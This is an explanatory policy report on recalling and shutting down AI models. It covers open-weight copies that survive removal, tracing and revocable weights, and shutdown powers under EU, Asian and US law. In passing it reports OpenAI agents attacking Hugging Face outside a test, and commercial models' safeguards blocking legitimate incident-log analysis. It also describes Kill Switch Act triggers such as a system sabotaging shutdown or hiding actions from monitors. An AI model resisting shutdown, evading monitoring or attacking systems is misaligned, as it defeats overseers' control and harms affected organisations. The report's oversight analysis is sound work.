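Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, deleting it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours of its researchers releasing it on 15 April 2024. The researchers said the next day that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, Android Authority reported. But several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

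OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had also put WizardLM-2 online almost as soon as it came out. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published after the withdrawal, OctoAI still invited readers to try the model. WizardLM-2 was a derivative of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, and OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search of its models for "WizardLM-2" would have found nothing.

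This case is good evidence that copies survive even when a developer removes a model within hours of release, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a model that everyone agreed was dangerous. Microsoft had skipped a test of WizardLM-2 rather than found that it failed one, so a host like OctoAI had little reason to think the model was doing harm. Hosts might well delete a model if its developer showed them that it helped people build weapons. Private downloaders might too, but nobody could check whether they had.

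Similar removals seem to have happened in 2026, though the evidence is thin. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an item on a small website, reports that Microsoft took down its official pages for Mage-Flow, a family of image models, but other people's converted versions stayed available. Users shared mirrors and advised each other to back up the related code. If this is typical, each removal prompts people to keep their own copies, which will make the next removal less effective. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that a legal notice from Meta led an open-source project to remove Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled.

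### Delisting and tracing

Delisting means that a library or cloud company stops offering a model. Hosts already do this, and it stops people who look for a model only in the usual places, which may be most people. In comments to NTIA, GitHub pointed out that material on the internet is obscure by default, and that wide availability depends largely on platforms. Solaiman and colleagues also think removing weights from libraries can limit malicious users' access. Someone who would have to find a torrent and set up unfamiliar software may give up.

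Delisting a model does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. Model libraries such as Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models, can also struggle to identify those that break their rules, according to Casper and colleagues.

A host can search for exact duplicates by comparing file fingerprints, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint. The technique is old and reliable, and it takes little computing power. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the search misses compressed and fine-tuned versions.

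Researchers are trying to recognise models that people have altered. One approach is to put a watermark into the weights, such as a pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a particular input. A watermark can help identify a model whose name has changed. But in the tests that Casper and colleagues cite, common modifications, including compression, further training and merging with another model, made some watermarks undetectable. People do all of these for innocent reasons.

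Another approach is to compare the weights of two models statistically and estimate whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little computation, so this could settle a dispute over whether M-Legal comes from M. Searching a whole library is much harder. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the relations among the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and users may add thousands of models in a day. Existing methods also work poorly on merged models, because these have several parents, and can miss a model that someone has deliberately disguised. A newer method may work from a model's answers alone, which would help when a company offers a derivative online but keeps its weights private.

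Better tracing would make delisting more thorough, but it would not delete copies on private disks, because investigators can only test models that somebody has published or put online. A developer who wants to enforce licence terms that require deletion must likewise first find out who has a copy.

### Weights that a developer could revoke

Developers could stop a released model later if they could make it depend on them in some way. Casper and colleagues discuss three designs for this, but their survey found no large developer that uses any of them for its open models.

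- **Hardware locking** ties a model to certified processors with secure components. In principle, the certificate could expire every month, and the developer could stop a model by refusing to renew it. This would need special hardware in every place where people run the model, and Casper and colleagues doubt that it would be practical beyond niche uses.
- **Encrypted weights** would rely on homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Users would hold the encrypted model but would need the developer to encrypt each of their requests. Existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of weights. Llama 3.1 405B has thousands of times as many.
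- **Split deployment** gives users most of the model while the developer keeps some of its layers on a server. The user's machine and the server have to exchange data for every word or fragment of a word, which makes the model slow. Attackers can also reconstruct a small missing part, or train a substitute for it. Researchers don't yet know how large the missing part of a big model would have to be to prevent this.

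All three would fail if someone obtained a complete, unencrypted set of weights even once, because the weights would then be an ordinary file that anyone could copy. They also cannot help with models that have already been released, and developers would have trouble persuading users to accept them. Casper and colleagues point out that models released this way are not open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. A hospital that chose an open model so that no outside company could interrupt its work would gain little from one that stopped working when a certificate expired.

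### Checking before the release

Because recall works so badly, the most useful measures are the ones developers take before publishing the weights. In a staged release, a developer first offers the model to a small group or only over a network, watches how people use it, and later publishes the weights if it finds no serious problems. The developer can still withdraw the model until it publishes the weights. Staged release needs no new technology, but Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025.

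Staged release has at least two weaknesses. A model can leak during the early stages, as LLaMA did after Meta restricted it to approved researchers. Some problems also take a long time to appear: NTIA quotes an estimate that serious research into a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Few developers will hold back a model for years while competitors release theirs.

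In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to see what someone else could do with the weights, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. The test is sensible because other people will modify the weights, but OpenAI was judging its own product and no outside body set the standard.

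Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Filtering an entire scientific field out of the training data seems to make models more resistant to later misuse. One such filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model a textbook and asking questions about it. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training have done worse. Casper and colleagues say that outside testers have usually reversed them with no more than several hundred steps of further training.

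Safeguards outside the weights offer even less protection. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 works because every request has to pass through it. A person who downloads an open model with a similar classifier can leave the classifier off.

### The argument over irreversible release

Both supporters and critics of open release accept that nobody can undo it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open models published on 24 July, six weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, acknowledges that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signatories are companies and organisations including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They disagree with the critics about whether these problems justify preventing a release.

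The case for restriction is that a developer can correct a mistake with a hosted model but not with an open one. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this for everyone using gpt-oss, its open-weight model. So it makes sense to ask for stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before starting a service. NTIA notes that most research on what models can do examines models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive too late for the restriction to work.

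Few of the critics want to ban open models altogether. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and think developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wants mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source project Drupal, reports Amodei's views in *Responsibility follows control*, his defence of open weights.

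The letter's signatories reply that being closed does not make a model safe. Attackers can break into closed models, and the models can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. If most organisations depend on a few hosted models, each one also becomes a single point of failure. The signatories want customers to be able to run models where they choose without being tied to one supplier. They don't discuss government shutdowns, but the June episode fits their argument. The order froze Fable 5 customers' work but had no effect on a company that was running an open model on its own machines.

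In July 2026, after the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). It instead used a local copy of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the company Z.ai. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). For a company in an emergency, a blocked request has a similar effect to a shutdown. Hugging Face (2026) has also argued to governments that running models on domestic hardware makes a country less dependent on foreign cloud companies.

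Many of those involved in this argument have money at stake. Chip makers and cloud companies that signed the letter earn money when customers run open models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to hosted models, but so do Google and OpenAI, which did sign. The conflict would exist even without these interests. A copy that no outsider can switch off protects a hospital against a supplier's bankruptcy or a foreign government's order, but it also protects a criminal from being cut off. None of the technical proposals can protect the hospital without also protecting the criminal, unless someone has the power to decide which users may continue.

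Buytaert accepts that the strongest argument for restricting the release of an open model is that it cannot be undone. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed that threshold, though he expected one to eventually.

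His requirement that blocking must help is hard to meet when several countries have capable developers. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety evaluations. Blocking only gpt-oss would have kept its weights out of circulation, but people who wanted a similar model could soon have used another. This is a good argument against one country acting alone to block an ordinary model. It is less convincing for a model well ahead of its rivals, because even a few months' delay could give others time to prepare.

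The length of that delay depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months in March 2026, but they took the figure from studies published in 2024 and 2025, so it may not describe this year's models well. If it still holds, anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as Fable 5 between December 2026 and June 2027. In June, the US government could respond to whatever danger it saw in Fable 5 by ordering one company to stop, but such an order would not stop a model that people had already downloaded. Software companies, hospitals and other likely targets have until such a model is released to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

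## Who has the power to order a shutdown or recall?

The US government stopped Fable 5 with an export-control directive, a tool designed to restrict foreign access to technology. Few governments have a law designed for stopping an AI system. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contained a binding requirement about stopping AI systems: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Perez counted a requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or made developers build in the ability to halt.

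Seven in forty probably understates how common such laws are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which have no legal force. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, although authorities have used these to take AI systems out of service.

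Depending on the power used, an order under the seven laws may end further supply, end a service, require whoever runs a particular system to switch it off, or apply to the underlying model.

| Power | Who can order whom | When | What the order can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79, 82 and 83 | A national market surveillance authority; the operator of a system | The system presents a risk, or formal faults persist | Further supply; systems in use, through a recall |
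| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission; the provider of a general-purpose model | Where the Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Further supply of the model; its use, through a recall |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | The competent state agency; the law names no single addressee | After a serious incident | Further supply and running systems |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency; developers, users and service providers | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | Running systems |
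| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40(3) | The Minister of Science and ICT; an AI business | After an investigation finds a breach | The business's supply of the system |
| China, measures of 2023 and 2026 | Several regulators; the service provider | The provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | The service |

Only Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model itself. The other powers apply to systems or services, so an authority that wanted to stop a model used in fifty products might have to act against each product separately.

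### The European Union

Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities power over AI systems that may present a risk. If an authority evaluates such a system and finds that it breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority can set the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days. If the operator does too little in that time, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. Other member states must take measures of their own once the EU's review procedure finds the national measure justified.

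Fifteen working days is about three weeks, which is longer than Fable 5 was offline. An authority can set a shorter deadline, but it still has to carry out an evaluation first.

Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the operator to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. The order has less effect in other countries, because the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified and may propose a different one.

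An authority can also recall a system over its paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists faults such as an improper CE marking (the label declaring that a product conforms to EU rules), a missing registration or unavailable technical documents. If the provider doesn't correct the fault within the time the authority gives it, the authority can restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. The measure has to be proportionate, so an authority is unlikely to recall a harmless system over one missing document.

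None of these articles lets an official stop a system directly. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it is for the person the adopter assigns to oversee the system. Perez points out that a public authority can affect a system already in use only because the Act's definition of recall includes disabling it. The authority orders a company to act and has to rely on it to comply, and nobody has to confirm to the authority that the system has stopped running.

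For general-purpose models, the European Commission has this power. Under *Article 93*, it may "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The provider is not free to ignore the request, because failing to comply can bring a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, which gives a cooperative company the chance to offer a milder measure.

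Under the Act's original timetable, all these powers applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect a few days earlier. The National Law Review reported that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties apply, an authority can't recall a system for breaching them. Perez's survey, dated 4 October 2026, is based on the 2024 text of the Act and gives no example of a withdrawal or recall under any of these articles. We can therefore only guess how quickly the Commission could get a model recalled.

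### What an EU recall would do to M

Suppose the Commission requires the developer of M, the hypothetical model with copies in five settings, to recall it. The developer can switch off its own service and remove M from the public library, but it can act against the reseller and the hospital group only through its contracts.

The Commission's order does not bind someone who has downloaded M, because Article 93 and the fine for non-compliance apply to providers of general-purpose models. A downloader who ignores the developer's request to delete the file may be breaching the licence but is not disobeying the Commission.

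The developer might comply in full while thousands of copies keep running. The Act defines a recall by its aim, so a developer that has done everything it can has arguably carried one out. But the definition covers systems, so the Commission would have to apply it to a model by analogy. No court has settled the matter, and the Commission could argue that a developer that published its weights created the problem and should not escape a fine because of it.

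Public authorities would need to issue further orders to other people to stop the other copies. The hospital group is a deployer, so a national authority could act under Article 79 against the system in the group's basement if it knew about the system and could show that the system itself presented a risk. The small software firm that made M-Legal might be the provider of a new system, or of a new model if its changes to M were large enough. An authority would then have to deal with the firm directly.

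The Act sometimes moves responsibility in this direction by design. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider, and the original provider loses that status for that system. The original provider must still give the new one information and reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that the Act requires this help for proving conformity with its rules, not for stopping the system. The duty to act can pass to a company that is less able to stop the system than the one that trained the model and still runs it. The original developer keeps its separate obligations as provider of the general-purpose model.

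None of these orders would apply to a copy of M that someone runs at home for private purposes. According to Perez, none of the forty instruments contains an order for model libraries either, even though one instruction to a large library could prevent more downloads than a hundred letters to users. The closest equivalent is in China, where the 2026 measures require app stores to refuse or delist offending apps, but that rule covers consumer apps and not weights.

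### Vietnam, Korea and China

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, the most complete of the national laws in dividing up responsibility for stopping a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies may also require a suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail first. The authority may also temporarily order the suspension or termination of systems that were already running when the law took effect, if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm, even when no incident has occurred. This power lasts for the period those systems are given to comply with the law, which is 18 months in healthcare, education and finance and 12 months elsewhere.

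Unlike the EU's power over models, Korea's power extends to people who use the technology, which matters for downloaded models. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a person who develops or uses the technology, or provides services with it, to activate an "emergency shutdown" when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The person must comply unless there is good cause not to. An agency head could therefore ask a hospital running M on its own machines to shut it down, and the wording perhaps covers a private downloader as well.

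An agency would still have to find the copy, and the copy would have to be in Korea. The user would also need a way to shut it down safely, but Korean law only allows the minister to recommend that people prepare one. No agency is in charge of such shutdowns, so Perez doubts that the power would work in an actual emergency. The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how it might be done. The act does allow orders to stop or correct a violation, but these come after an investigation, so they suit a company that has neglected its duties better than a system that is causing harm now.

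China's 2023 measures on generative AI, by contrast, are mainly about controlling information, so a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators usually begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The state internet authority can have other bodies take technical measures against services from outside mainland China.

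The 2026 measures, in force since 15 July, apply to AI services that imitate human interaction. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the records. Regulators can suspend new registrations and, if the provider will not make corrections, order it to stop the service. Fines reach at most 200,000 yuan, and only when users' lives or health have suffered, so a large company has far more to lose from a shutdown than from a fine. The measures would not cover a copy of M on a Chinese company's own computers unless that company used it to offer such a service.

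### The United States

No AI-specific law in force in the United States gives a public authority the power to order the shutdown of a running AI system. Perez found none at the federal level. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump's administration issued a week before the June directive, provides only for voluntary access to new models before release. The relevant section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, recommends internal controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

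California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but neither law gives the officials who receive the reports any power to interrupt the model. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and, when New York's law takes effect in January 2027, to an office in that state's Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

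California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to a shutdown power. Developers it covers must build a hidden label into the images and other content that their systems produce. If a developer learns that a licensee has altered the system so that it can't include the label, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The state's attorney general can ask a court to enforce this. No comparable rule covers a licensee that uses the system dangerously.

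In 2024, California's legislature approved a more general bill on large AI models, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a model, the model itself, and every derivative the developer controlled. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

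Without the limit to derivatives under the developer's control, no company could have published weights and obeyed the law. But the limit also excluded the copies that are hardest to stop. M's developer would have had to be able to shut down its own service and its own fine-tuned versions, while M-Legal and the files on downloaders' disks would have been exempt. SB 1047 was also mainly about a company's ability to carry out a shutdown. Perez identifies the federal AI Kill Switch Act as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

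California lawmakers made a much narrower proposal in 2026. The PAUSE Act would have required a companion chatbot to stop talking to a user who expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator working for the company had reviewed the exchange. The bill did not become law. Twelve states have passed chatbot laws that require referral to crisis services, but none requires the company to end the conversation.

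### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

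The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. It applies to any company that runs such a system, offers it to others over a network, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means revenue from the particular system, a model as new as Fable 5 was in June would not be covered in its first year. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, and could close this gap in doing so.

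Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could use the emergency power after determining that one of these had occurred:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
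- it concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls loss of control.

The order would have to be proportionate. The company would then preserve the weights and usage data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would check this by audit, inspection or other means. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers. Requiring the company to confirm compliance and officials to verify it is still a clear advance on EU law.

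A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer in five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

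*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. A credible risk of an incident matters only for the abilities that the Secretary may require companies to maintain. The bill probably would not have authorised the June shutdown, because Fable 5 had not killed anyone or resisted a shutdown, and the government was concerned that people could misuse it.

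The AI kill switch bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents were no longer in one when they broke into another company's systems. The objection about the unreleased model is harder to answer, because the bill covers companies only for technology they offer to others.

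The bill would do little about open-weight models. The developer of M could be ordered to shut down its own service, and so could the reseller, if it earned enough from M. The hospital group could not, because it does not offer M to anyone else, and neither could M-Legal's maker, because it is too small. A company that published weights but never ran the model as a service would fall outside the definition. The Secretary could widen the rule when revising the definitions, since one factor to consider is how a developer makes its weights available.

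Perez also finds that the bill has no time limit for an order and no conditions for bringing a system back, so a company could comply fully and still not know how to get its model running again.

By late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. His prospects may improve then. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, though it describes the direction of AI policy as unclear.

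The members who write AI policy are paying more attention to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. None of these requirements would give anyone the power to order a shutdown. As introduced, the bill would also prevent states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but had not published new bill text by late November.

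### What has stopped AI systems so far

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

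In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows:

- 76 private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product;
- 58 orders by government agencies;
- 41 court orders;
- 34 cut-offs by a platform or cloud company;
- 32 technical stops built into the system.

Public authorities accounted for 99 of the 241 stops, although Perez's other study, a survey of AI instruments, found little law on shutdowns. California suspended the driverless-testing permit of the car company Pony.ai in 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two crashes. A Brazilian court stopped facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. These authorities relied on laws about vehicles, aircraft and public administration, which the survey excludes. Such laws are strong where AI is part of an activity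 that needs a permit. Public powers over general-purpose models, which need no permit, are much weaker.

Another caveat about the 80% figure is that Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one with no stop.

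The models also classified each incident by whether a stop would have been possible, and they classified none as impossible even in principle. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending and influenced bail and sentencing in US courts for years. Its inaccuracy and racial bias were well documented, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

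This would be a strong argument for new legal powers if the classification were reliable. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had registered publicly, but he registered them after both models had finished and he had looked at 200 of the incidents. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, and changed the classification of five.

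A bigger problem is a rule that Perez gave the models, which required them to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 were instead counted as technical gaps, on the grounds that no reliable way exists to screen out such content beforehand, legal gaps would fall to 257 of 632, or 41%. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice. His own check reverses only the 78 cases that the rule had settled after a disagreement, and it still leaves the legal share at 68% or more. The finding that most harmful systems go unstopped is more robust, holding for 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically.

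The database is also biased because it contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a system that someone quietly switched off before it caused harm. It overrepresents recent and visible harms, such as deepfakes.

For agentic systems, among which Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots, the pattern is the reverse.

| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
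|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Physical harms show a similar reversal, with 13 legal gaps and 51 technical ones. If this is right, it makes sense for a law like the Kill Switch Act to require companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, as well as to let officials order a stop. But Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, and the models were less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was than at identifying what had stopped it. The 30 technical gaps among agentic systems include 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents, so they are better evidence about driverless cars that failed to brake than about an agent that books flights or writes code.

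For such agents, Perez wants legislation that would let the responsible agency give emergency orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry agents' requests to their tools. The agency could issue these orders only to prevent serious and imminent harm, and each would soon expire unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. No instrument in his survey contains such a power. With it, an official could order the public library to remove M and cloud companies to stop the downloaders who run it on rented machines, without waiting for M's developer to persuade them. The official would still need separate orders for the hospital group and anyone else with a copy on their own hardware.

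## What must the developer and the adopters each do?

The people who make or use a faulty AI system will often learn of the fault before any official does. The EU AI Act therefore requires them to act without waiting for an order, but only if the system is high-risk. This category covers uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply.

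### A faulty triage system

Suppose a software company uses the hypothetical model M to build a triage system, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, and sells it to forty hospitals. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider of the system, each hospital is a deployer, and M's developer is the provider of the model. Nurses at one hospital notice that the system ranks women with chest pain too low.

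Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to act, even without proof, if it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk. The hospital must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the software company or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it identifies a serious incident, such as a death, it must tell the software company immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the company, the reporting rules for the company apply to the hospital instead.

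The duty to suspend covers only risks from using the system according to its instructions. If the ranking goes wrong because staff enter data that the instructions exclude, the wording doesn't require the hospital to stop using the system, although the hospital must still report any serious incident. The paragraph also doesn't specify when a hospital may start using the system again.

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, if the software company has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the hospitals. If the system presents a risk, the company must investigate the causes with the hospital that reported it and inform the authorities.

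The other 39 hospitals depend on this notice because the hospital that found the fault doesn't have to warn them and probably doesn't know who they are.

The hospital must stop using the system if it may be dangerous, while the company must correct or stop it if it breaks the Act's rules. If the system is dangerous but the company believes it complies, Article 20 expressly requires the company only to investigate and report. The Act's rules on risk management and accuracy are broad, so the company would struggle to defend its claim of compliance for long, but it might argue for a few weeks while patients were waiting.

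Suppose the company traces the fault to M itself. Neither article requires anything of M's developer, because M is a general-purpose model and not a high-risk system, so the company has to rely on an agreement with the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Complying includes carrying out recalls, so the agreement should cover them.

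Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the software company downloaded M anonymously, M's developer may not know there is anyone to make an agreement with. A licence the company accepted when downloading M might count as an agreement, though a standard licence is unlikely to oblige the developer to help with a recall.

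### What applies now

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Articles 20, 25 and 26 together. Its stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model for companies that build on it, and keep the documents current | The model's provider, with an exemption for some open-source models | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market on that date |
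| Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Same dates |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall, and inform adopters (Article 20) | The provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Suspend use and inform others (Article 26(5)) | The deployer of a high-risk system | Same dates as Article 20 |
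| Take over the provider's duties after certain changes (Article 25) | Whoever makes the change | Same dates as Article 20 |

Some systems may be exempt from the postponed duties even after these dates. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to its operators only when its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus, one unit lawfully placed on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If the company lawfully sells the triage system to a single hospital in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to others without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private hospital, however, could use an unchanged system for years without a duty under Article 26 to suspend it.

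This exemption rewards companies for leaving old designs alone, but a shutdown could force a change that ends it. If M's developer retired M in 2028, the software company would have to replace it in the triage system. That might well count as a significant change, and the company would then have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems while trying to get the system working again at forty hospitals.

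### The developer of a general-purpose model

M's developer already has to document M for companies that build on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documents must cover matters such as intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, and the developer must update them throughout the model's life. An adopter could learn of a flaw from an update, but updating documents is a poor way to send an urgent warning. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has the capabilities that lead to this classification.

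The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce its risks. It can show compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. If a developer finds that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, or foresees that they soon will be, Measure 4.2 of the code requires the developer to reduce them to an acceptable level before proceeding, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

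Measure 4.2 is the closest thing to a recall duty that already applies to general-purpose models, but each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's requirements. The measure has no deadline for a recall and doesn't specify what recalling a downloadable model would involve. The code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

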